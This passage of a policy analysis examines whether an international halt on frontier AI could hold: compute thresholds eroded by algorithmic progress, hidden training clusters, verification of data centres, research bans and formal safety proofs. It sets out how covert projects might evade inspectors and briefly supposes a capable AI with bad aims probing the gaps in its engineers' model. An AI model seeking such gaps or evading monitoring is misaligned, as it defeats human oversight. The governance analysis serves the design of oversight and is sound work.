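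This is the reason for the research ban. The list of approved methods partly addresses the problem, because declared runs could not use newly discovered techniques. Erosion would then mainly help people who train in secret. How quickly it helped them would depend on how well the ban worked, as the next table shows. Its last column gives the time until a secret run of 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 10^26 FLOP that uses the methods available at the start. The two lower rates illustrate a research ban that partly succeeds.

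| Improvement in methods per year | Effective gain after five years | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 7,776× | 2.6 |
| 3× | 243× | 4.2 |
| 1.5× | 7.6× | 11 |
| 1.2× | 2.5× | 25 |

A low cap on training compute might erode more slowly than these headline rates suggest. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations do little for small training runs and help more as the runs grow. In a hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If much of the measured progress is like this, a project that has to stay small to stay hidden would benefit less from it. A ban on large runs would also deprive researchers of the experiments that show which ideas work at scale.

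But progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Governments would have time to lower the thresholds if progress were steady, but another jump like that might come with little warning. AI that does not rely on deep learning could need far less compute from the start, and MIRI concedes that its treaty would not be robust to that.

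### Rules that start at 10^26

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread. Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much compute the leading models used, and public estimates were typically too high.

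A rule that applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs misses most of Anthropic's Claude models from 2026. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says that relying on the threshold alone kept the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish also wants rules to account for what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

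Lowering the threshold tenfold is sensible, but threefold yearly gains in training efficiency would cancel the change in about two years, and sixfold gains in about fifteen months. A single threshold also treats developers unequally. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, its models are more capable at any given number of FLOP, and a threshold low enough to cover them will also cover weaker models from other companies.

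Signs of this appeared in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that each new GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last until GPT-5 broke the pattern. If OpenAI had continued it, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training.

Developers have started to discuss other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect what a model learns later from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve science problems. It is also less suited to a treaty between rivals, because inspectors need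 access to the model to measure loss but can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they run.

MIRI's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, so it would still cover models trained with far less compute than 10^26. But the disclosure narrows its margin of safety. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would need 4.2 years of threefold annual progress to catch up with a frontier at 10^26, compared with 6.3 years if the frontier were at 10^27. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic said "most" models and guesses that its strongest ones took more, perhaps 3 × 10^26. Catching up would then take 5.2 years.

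### The remaining leaks

The most immediate problem is the chips that already exist. MIRI estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Ten thousand of those at one undeclared site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months, even if methods did not improve. The number of chips to find is also growing, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year. Inspectors would have to locate these chips before they could confirm that the halt was holding. The treaty's 120 days look optimistic, because MIRI's own timetable for locating clusters runs into the second year for the smallest.

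Small clusters could also be used together to train a model. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if splitting the work between sites caused no loss of efficiency. But slow connections between sites waste much of that capacity, which is why the treaty bans research into better ways of training across them. The treaty also counts any chips that are networked to share a workload as one cluster. That closes the legal loophole, but inspectors would still have to discover that a hundred ordinary server rooms were linked.

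Models that anyone can download cannot be recalled. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were freely available. In its draft, MIRI accepts that people will keep using these models and tries only to stop large modifications. But 16 H100s can do 10^23 FLOP of post-training, the draft's limit, in about ten weeks. An undeclared cluster could therefore reach that limit in a tenth of the time it would need to reach the limit on new models. The post-training limit is probably the draft's weakest number, because much of recent models' capability comes from post-training.

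Some countries may also stay out of a halt. MIRI estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Denying chips to non-members would lengthen that delay, but the effect would shrink as good models came to need fewer chips.

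The way around a halt that has grown most since 2025 is using existing models to do forbidden research. MIRI planned to enforce the research ban by interviewing scientists and tracking where they work. That makes sense when a few thousand people have the relevant skills, but much less if a model on a permitted cluster can do the same work. MIRI says it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. A halt that began now would depend on the second, harder check.

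### The compute "pause button"

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to enforce a halt, a "Compute Pause Button" that would build much of the enforcement into the hardware. The proposal, co-written by PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma, first appeared in June 2025. Chips would carry tamper-proof limits on the number of operations they can perform, or would need regular licences to keep working. Manufacturers could also sell them in fixed sets that cannot connect to larger clusters. A global registry would track each chip from the factory to its user, and export controls and production quotas would limit the supply. The paper compares the technical, tracking and legal measures to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing.

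Most of these mechanisms come from earlier work at MIRI, so the proposals are more similar than they look. They differ mainly in what has to exist first. MIRI's treaty starts with inspectors at physical sites because the security of current chips is too weak for rival governments to rely on. MIRI expects good on-chip controls to need another two to five years of development, plus time to make new chips or refit old ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the hardware changes in particular are not ready. A pause button could therefore make a halt easier to maintain after several years, but it could not enforce one that started in 2027.

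They are also less strict about scale. They cite, as examples, existing proposals to cap a training run at 10^25 FLOP and a cluster at 10^20 operations per second. The cluster cap is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, compared with MIRI's limit of 16. A cluster just under the cap, running at half its capacity, would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over two days, so the cluster cap would achieve very little unless someone also monitored each run.

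They would counter erosion by having an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. This keeps the rule up to date for developers who declare their runs, and it costs much less than policing research. But a lower threshold does nothing about a secret project unless inspectors can also find smaller clusters, which gets harder with each revision.

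Plan A takes a third approach to research. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The full scenario, published on the AI Futures Project's site, would make all AI research public. As backslashN understands the reasoning, sharing is safe as long as monitors cover every cluster large enough to exploit the results, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that smaller clusters are enough. Another participant in that thread concluded that covert projects would be easier than Kokotajlo and colleagues assume, so the pause could not last as long. Publication would give secret projects each new method, so MIRI's ban is better on this point if governments can enforce it.

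### How long a halt could hold

MIRI admits that the treaty may not last as long as the safety work requires. The erosion rates roughly suggest that, if ordinary research continued, a halt would probably hold for three to five years. After that, a training run at a site inspectors might well miss could match the frontier of late 2026. Companies already run such models, so this would not in itself be a catastrophe. But the cap would no longer keep secret projects below the level at which governments had decided to stop, and further progress would take them past it.

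A research ban that held yearly improvement to 1.5× would extend this to about eleven years, close to the delay Plan A aims for. Extending it to twenty-five years would require holding yearly improvement to 1.2×, which means preventing about five-sixths of the progress expected at the threefold rate, or nine-tenths at the sixfold rate. Nobody has tried to suppress a field this large and commercially valuable, so there is little evidence that a ban could prevent that much progress. Yudkowsky estimates that the safety work could take at least thirty years, which would require an even stricter ban.

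A well-enforced halt that starts soon could therefore plausibly last around ten years, provided that intelligence services find nearly every hidden site with 10,000 chips or more. One such site would be enough to match most of Anthropic's 2026 models within months, however well the research ban worked. If inspectors cannot stop existing models from doing forbidden research, methods might keep improving at roughly the present rate, and three to five years would be a better estimate.

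## How completely compliance could be verified

A halt can last ten years only if somebody finds nearly all of the large hidden sites. Total verification would go further and find every violation, however small, while adequate verification would find any significant violation early enough for the other parties to respond. American officials settled for adequate verification when they negotiated missile limits with the Soviet Union.

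### The standard that missile negotiators chose

In a report on SALT II, a planned treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons, the Carter administration conceded that the Soviet Union might get away with some cheating. It expected to discover, early enough to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critical account. *SALT II* (Milburn and Watman, 1979) defined adequate verification as the level that makes timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a capability that nobody could attain, and instead spoke of levels of confidence, from very low to high.

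The closest precedent for a maximal AI demand is probably the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles but could not be fully verified. Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the talks began, explained why in a speech included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Inspectors would count the declared missiles, watch the Soviets destroy them and revisit the old sites at short notice, but Nitze admitted that the Soviets could still hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. Nitze considered the risk tolerable because the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without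 American intelligence noticing.

This reasoning applies only partly to AI. A hidden training run also needs things that outsiders might notice, such as chips and a large power supply. But a finished model needs no test flights or bases, and its owners can test it indoors and copy it like any other file. Inspectors who discover the project at that stage may be too late, so they would have to find it during training or earlier.

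The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but its inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last of the banned missiles were eliminated. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), ending inspections left the treaty vulnerable. American officials became aware of a Russian violation after 2010, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Under an indefinite pause, governments would have to fund and admit inspectors for as long as it lasted.

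### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose inspectors look for secret projects once a month, and each check has a 20% chance of finding one that exists. The chance of finding it within n months is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 74% after six months and 93% after twelve. The chance approaches 100% but never reaches it, so repeating an imperfect check can't produce total verification.

The calculation assumes that the project runs throughout, that the monthly chance of discovery stays at 20%, and that each check is independent of the others. The last assumption is doubtful. If inspectors overlooked a site in January because it wasn't on their list of suspects, they will probably overlook it in February for the same reason. Suppose that half of all secret projects have a 40% chance of discovery each month and the other half have none. The average chance in the first month is still 20%, but from the second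 month on, the cumulative chance of discovery is lower than the calculation predicts.

| Months of checking | Chance of discovery if checks are independent | Chance if half of all projects are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 6 | 74% | 48% |
| 12 | 93% | 50% |
| 24 | 99.5% | 50% |

Inspectors would gain more from adding a different method than from repeating the same one. Milburn and Watman calculated that a new Soviet weapon, which would have to go through development, testing, production and deployment, would escape detection about 6% of the time even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage. Those stages would also take at least ten years, while a secret AI project could finish much sooner.

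The speed of detection matters because other countries need time to respond. A breakout is a secret or open resumption of forbidden development, and the response window is the time another country has to answer it before losing its position. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about four months for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding the site each month, independent of earlier months, they would have a 59% chance of finding it before the run ended. If other governments needed the last two months to organise a response, the chance of finding it in time would fall to 36%. Raising that to 90% would require a monthly chance of about 68%.

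A site with 1,000 chips is harder to find, but it would need about three years to complete the same run. A search with a 7% chance of finding the site each month would find it before the run finished in nine cases out of ten. Verification can therefore be adequate even if the search for small sites is weak, provided that algorithmic progress doesn't let them finish much faster.

Inspectors also have to avoid accusing the innocent. If they check 100 compliant sites every month, and each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, they will get an average of 100 × 12 × 0.01 = 12 false alarms a year. Extending the checks to 10,000 small, compliant sites with the same error rate would raise the average to 1,200.

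Suppose that one of the 100 sites is cheating and has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm. In the first month there will be an average of 0.2 true alarms and 0.99 false ones, so any given alarm has about a 17% chance of being true. That is enough to justify asking questions or visiting the site, but governments should want far stronger evidence before imposing sanctions, let alone launching the military strikes that MIRI's draft agreement allows. Milburn and Watman thought that the United States could act on mere suspicion of Soviet cheating because its first step would be to ask, and the answer would itself be evidence.

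Even good evidence may not settle whether a party has complied. *Verification* (Krass 1985), a book for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes how equally competent experts can agree on what intelligence data show but disagree bitterly about what they mean. American officials once showed journalists infrared films of what they said were arms shipments from Nicaragua to El Salvador, and one journalist could see only fuzzy white objects. Records of a chip's computations would be no easier for the public to judge.

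### Why proving compliance exposes secrets

Arms control could spare rivals the cost of arming, but states have rarely agreed to it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) attributes this mainly to the need for monitoring. A state has to be open enough about its weapons to prove that it is complying, but the same openness may help an enemy defeat it. If no level of openness is both enough to prove compliance and safe for the state, the two sides reach no agreement, even when both would be better off with one.

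The problem is likely to be worse for technologies with both civilian and military uses, which *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more inspectors need to see. AI chips are an extreme case because the same chips in the same building can be used to answer customers' questions, train a forbidden model or do work for the army. Inspectors can't tell which by counting the chips.

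Fear of exposing secrets has undermined verification before. According to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he worried that foreign powers would learn about his security apparatus and use that knowledge to attack him. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors might have learned biotechnology companies' trade secrets.

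But inspections need not leak confidential information. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) saying that the agency has handled confidential information from nuclear sites since 1970 without a substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure. The agency was judging its own record, much of which concerns civilian industry, but the record is still reasonably good evidence that governments can run a discreet inspectorate for decades. AI inspections would be a harder test, because an inspector who copied a model's weights (its trained parameters) would have the product itself.

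*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that control of superintelligence could succeed even if the balance between openness and security is imperfect, because a race to build it would be self-defeating. This seems right if governments also see the race that way, but a government that expects to win and benefit has much less reason to accept inspectors.

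### Checking data centres without reading their secrets

The most ambitious attempt to escape the conflict is the scheme that Harack and colleagues published in July 2025 through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They wanted conclusions that would survive changes in technology and politics, so they made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
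- Algorithmic progress may be fast.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

They also assumed that states would cheat whenever they thought they could get away with it. The scheme depends on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters that fix the content of some data without revealing it. If somebody later hands over different data, the strings will not match. In the version that uses separate verification hardware, the process would work roughly as follows:

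1. The parties jointly inspect the hardware in a data centre and monitor it from then on, so that nobody can tamper with it.
2. Narrow-purpose devices on the network produce commitments to all the data that the chips exchange.
3. The owner sends the underlying data, including code and model parameters, in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that the parties built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, run the other side's tests and release only the results.

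The tests can also stay secret, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model to pass them. A second version would use "confidential computing", a feature already present in some leading AI chips that lets two parties run a calculation without seeing each other's data. States could run both versions at once, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the whole system.

Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about adding new verification features to AI chips. These would take years to design and deploy, and nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The separate devices could be simpler, and rivals could make them together in older factories. They might take as little as several months of focused work, though the cost and difficulty of installing them at scale are unknown.

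| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

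Chips in weapons and other mobile devices remain hard to verify because they move, do sensitive work and may reveal military plans to a rival that can track them. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing and closely monitoring the hardware while concealing its location. They expect this to help, but not enough to make detailed rules for weapons politically easy.

The "yes" for data centres is encouraging, but it doesn't mean total verification. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, who testified about the INF Treaty that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". A government can open a declared data centre to inspectors far more easily than it can prove that no undeclared one exists. Harack and colleagues propose accounting for as much of the known chip supply as possible to limit what could be hidden.

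Even very good accounting can leave a lot of compute unaccounted for. If a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of their working time, the remaining 1% is equivalent to the full working time of 10,000 chips. If a cheat could combine that time efficiently, as the first pessimistic assumption allows, it would be enough for 10^26 FLOP in about four months. It would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day.

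### What is ready and what is missing

MIRI's survey of verification methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), is closer to existing equipment. Scher and Thiergart consider how the United States and China might locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not doing a large training run, and test each other's models. They assume strong political support and a well-resourced state trying to cheat.

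| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips have not moved | Almost immediate | Requires physical access |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs better protection against tampering | A stolen key could fake the location |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups are not training a model together | Probably minor changes to existing technology | Requires physical access and monitoring |
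| A secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing | Under two years to design and test one version | Must survive attacks by its owner |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | Activity logs are honest | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Such a centre is hard to create |
| Secure tests of models | The tested model is the real one | Basic versions soon | May not withstand a hostile state |
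| Whistleblowers and interviews | Many kinds of violation | Strong precedent | Depends on people talking |

Slowing the connections between groups of chips could help enforce a cap on training compute, but only if the cap is high enough. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer text questions send and receive very little, so slow connections mainly restrict training. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. If these were H100s, one group would need about 25 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the method could effectively enforce a cap at that level. But one group could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, so inspectors would need another method to enforce a cap that low.

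The vast majority of the methods in the survey need years of research. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. If chips cannot report their own location, for instance, inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras. MIRI's *Summary* of March 2026 repeated that such inspections could begin almost immediately, and described secure chips and trusted computing facilities as good targets for research.

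The claim is convincing for locating declared chips but less so for the other goals. Cameras can't show what a chip is calculating. Temporary access to the code would help inspectors learn what permitted work looks like from outside, but it would also expose more secrets. Physical access therefore replaces a technical problem with the political one that Coe and Vaynman identified. It also doesn't help with sites that inspectors don't know about.

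*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, supports this picture. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features in the chips, two use outside devices, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the hardware layers until there is substantial progress, but they think the human layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. The studies are not fully independent, since Scher also worked on the Oxford study and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford study and the RAND paper.

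A treaty that needed strong verification on its first day would have to wait for this work or begin with intrusive inspections. Harack and colleagues think serious preparation must start at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification. The Institute for Progress has urged the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would be useful for pacing AI development as well as for halting it.

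### Whether anyone could verify a ban on research

Research is the hardest thing to inspect because it can leave so little physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on research, but does not try to settle which research governments should prohibit. About half of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

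Inspectors are more likely to detect the later stages of research, when researchers need more chips to test which ideas work at scale. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and reject any runs that use relevant new methods. A secret team could still discover a new method, but it could not exploit the discovery in the world's large declared data centres. This is probably the most valuable check on the list because it works even if inspectors never find the team.

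Known AI companies are easier to watch. AI reviewers could search their code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Other governments would still need to know that the review happened every time and that nobody had fooled the AI. Human auditors could work inside the companies full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Inspectors could also look for unexplained improvements in models, but current tests are so unreliable that finding one would justify only an investigation.

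Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective ways to detect secret projects. How well they work depends heavily on how many people a project needs. If each member has an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 500 people has a 99% chance of being exposed within the year, while one with 20 people has an 18% chance. As AI takes over research, a secret project may need very few people.

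The experience of past whistleblowers is also discouraging. In the cases Beri (2026) studied, whistleblowers suffered retaliation 57–67% of the time. More than 90% were insiders, and only 13% reported anonymously. The figures cover only people who came forward, so they don't measure how many others kept quiet. Scher suggests rewards, anonymous channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which should make reporting more likely.

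A ban could work without catching everyone who breaks it, because most people obey laws and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort behind it to 1% to 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in the same proportion, methods that had been improving threefold each year would improve by a factor of 1.01 to 1.12, slow enough for a fixed compute cap to last for decades.

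But Scher calls the guess speculative, and the proportional assumption is probably too generous. Rival labs often duplicate each other's work, so losing most of them would not mean losing most of the discoveries. And once AI models can do the research themselves, a secret project needs only chips and a capable model. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest challenge. Governments could monitor what models do on declared chips, but running a model takes relatively few chips, so they could be confident of compliance only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

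Monitoring on that scale would intrude on people's privacy because it would cover the questions they ask AI models and the answers they receive. If software wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in 100,000 and the monitored models handled a billion conversations a day, reviewers would receive 10,000 innocent conversations every day. Scher's other options include surveillance software on researchers' computers, secure offices without personal devices, sting operations and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Monitoring AI systems instead of people would raise fewer objections, but it is difficult to monitor everything a model does for its users without also reading what they wrote.

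Scientists would lose freedom as well as privacy. Researchers doing high-risk work might have to register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts very rarely allow. They think the US Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so restricting trained models would be legally easier than restricting ideas. The United States treats nuclear weapon designs as secret by default, but AI methods are harder to isolate because the same technique may improve both a medical model and a general-purpose one.

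Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science, and that even well-meaning officials could damage permitted research. A cap on large training runs avoids most of these dangers because inspectors can focus on data centres. But a decades-long halt also needs the research ban, and even adequate verification of that ban may be impossible once a few people with a capable model and a small hidden cluster can do the research.

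## Whether an AI system could be shown safe in advance

Ending a halt requires evidence about the AI itself. The strictest demand is for proof of safety before anyone builds a powerful system. Campaigners often use "proof" loosely, but some researchers mean a mathematical proof and have tried to work out what one would require.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a system meets a written specification. Imagine a hospital pump that must give a patient no more than 10 units of a drug per hour. Its program keeps a running total, which starts each hour at zero. When a nurse requests a dose, the program adds it to the total. If the sum is 10 or less, the pump releases the drug and the sum becomes the new total. Otherwise nothing happens. The proof has two steps:

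1. At the start of the hour the total is 0, which is within the limit.
2. If the total is within the limit before a request, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the program either leaves it alone or replaces it with a number that has just passed the check.

The total therefore never exceeds 10, whatever the nurse requests and in whatever order. Testing could not establish this because there are too many sequences of requests to try.

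The patient could still die. The specification covers each clock hour separately, so the pump can release 10 units at 10:59 and another 10 at 11:00. The proof also assumes ordinary arithmetic. If the pump's processor stores the total in 8 bits, it can count only to 255 before restarting from 0. If the pump has already given 6 units and receives a mistaken request for 250, the processor records the new total of 256 as 0. The request passes the check and the pump releases 250 units. The recorded total never goes above 10, so nothing in the log looks wrong.

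Both proofs are correct, but the clock-hour rule was a bad specification and ordinary arithmetic was a bad model of the machine. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) tells reviewers to check both whether the proof is sound and whether the verified model matches the real system.

### The programme of proofs for AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. However intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation, even when finding it is very hard, so people could safely accept a proof from an AI they did not trust.

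Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI would rewrite these as ordinary code that carries its own proof. They did not expect to verify the networks directly, because the inner workings looked too messy. Chips would run only code that came with a proof. To stop a terrorist from making a virus, for example, the biology software, the chips it ran on and the DNA synthesis machine would each require a proof of safety before acting. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to the approval of new drugs, except that the hardware would enforce the requirement.

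For 15 years, the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was reportedly 00000000. Even a flawless proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code could have been almost worthless, because the code was so easy to guess.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Bengio and Russell, turned the idea into a research programme. A guaranteed safe system needs three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. In the pump example, the arithmetic is the world model, the limit of 10 units is the specification and the two-step proof is the certificate.

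Each part comes in grades, some of which are much easier to reach than others:

| Part | Lowest grade | A middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |
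| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | Automated attacks that search for failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Despite its title, "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (Dalrymple et al., 2024) accepts a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm and leaves society to decide how much risk is tolerable. A demand for zero risk therefore goes beyond one of the field's most ambitious safety proposals.

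Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA has since dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the required skills anyway.

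In May 2026 the next director, Ammann, announced a bigger change in *Safeguarded AI*. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It moved £18 million from training AI to building tools for proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. One candidate was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems rely on. An earlier American military programme set a good precedent by putting verified software on a helicopter, where it withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

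This work is useful, but it is no longer an attempt to delay powerful AI until it is proven safe. American officials seem to be taking a similar approach. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) describes formal methods as a possible way to guarantee boundaries on AI systems, a more modest goal than proving the AI itself safe.

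Research on the original goal continues. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their environment, with measurable error, in a form that a verifier can analyse. The paper describes a vision, though parts of it have worked in separate studies. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make such a model safe. Errors can also enter through the agent's memory, planning or actions, and persist when the model updates.

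### Three objections

Nobody knows how to precisely define "harmless" for a system that can do almost anything. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable stand-in for harm might work until a capable system optimised for it and found harmful advice that the measure rated as harmless.

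They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal target, so theirs is not the only one with this difficulty. That is true, but a rough target may be good enough for training a model and still be useless as the premise of a guarantee. Their better reply is that many narrow systems don't need a definition of harm. Engineers could aim to prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, or that an AI chip stops working outside a permitted area. The chip would help enforce a halt, while the synthesiser would be safe only with respect to the pathogens on its list.

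A second objection is that nobody can model the physical world exactly, and a proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, compares the programme with the models that structural engineers use to estimate forces on a bridge, and points out that its advocates hope for much stronger guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on details of human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws.

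Their answer is to include the uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A system that is provably safe relative to the model will then stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If the system acts once a minute for a year, n is 525,600. An ε of one in a million guarantees only a 59% chance of a safe year, and a 99% guarantee needs an ε of roughly one in 50 million. The true chance of a safe year could be higher, but nobody could prove that from the model. An error rate that low seems very hard to justify for a model of human behaviour. The model could instead allow for any human behaviour within a broad range, but the system would then have to be safe against all of it, which might leave it able to do very little.

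Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is clever but probably doesn't show that models can be accurate enough to prove an AI safe. A dangerous AI needs to understand only the parts of the world that its own plan depends on, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan it might try.

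Bridges offer a more encouraging comparison, though a limited one, because a capable AI with bad aims, unlike a bridge, might look for the gaps in its engineers' model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade, even though the engineers' models were only approximate.

The third objection comes from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. If a perfect safety checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself and misbehaves only when the answer is "safe", so the checker would be wrong about that program whatever it answered. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further and argues that even if someone built a safe system, nobody could prove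 it safe.

The theorem does not support that conclusion, because it rules out only a method that works for every possible program, not proofs about particular programs, such as the one in the pump. A regulator could refuse any system that came without a valid proof. This would reject some safe systems but, if the specification and world model were right, would never admit an unsafe one. *On Controllability of AI* bases its broader claim on quoted experts, one of whom describes the impossibility of proving things about very complex systems as an intuition.

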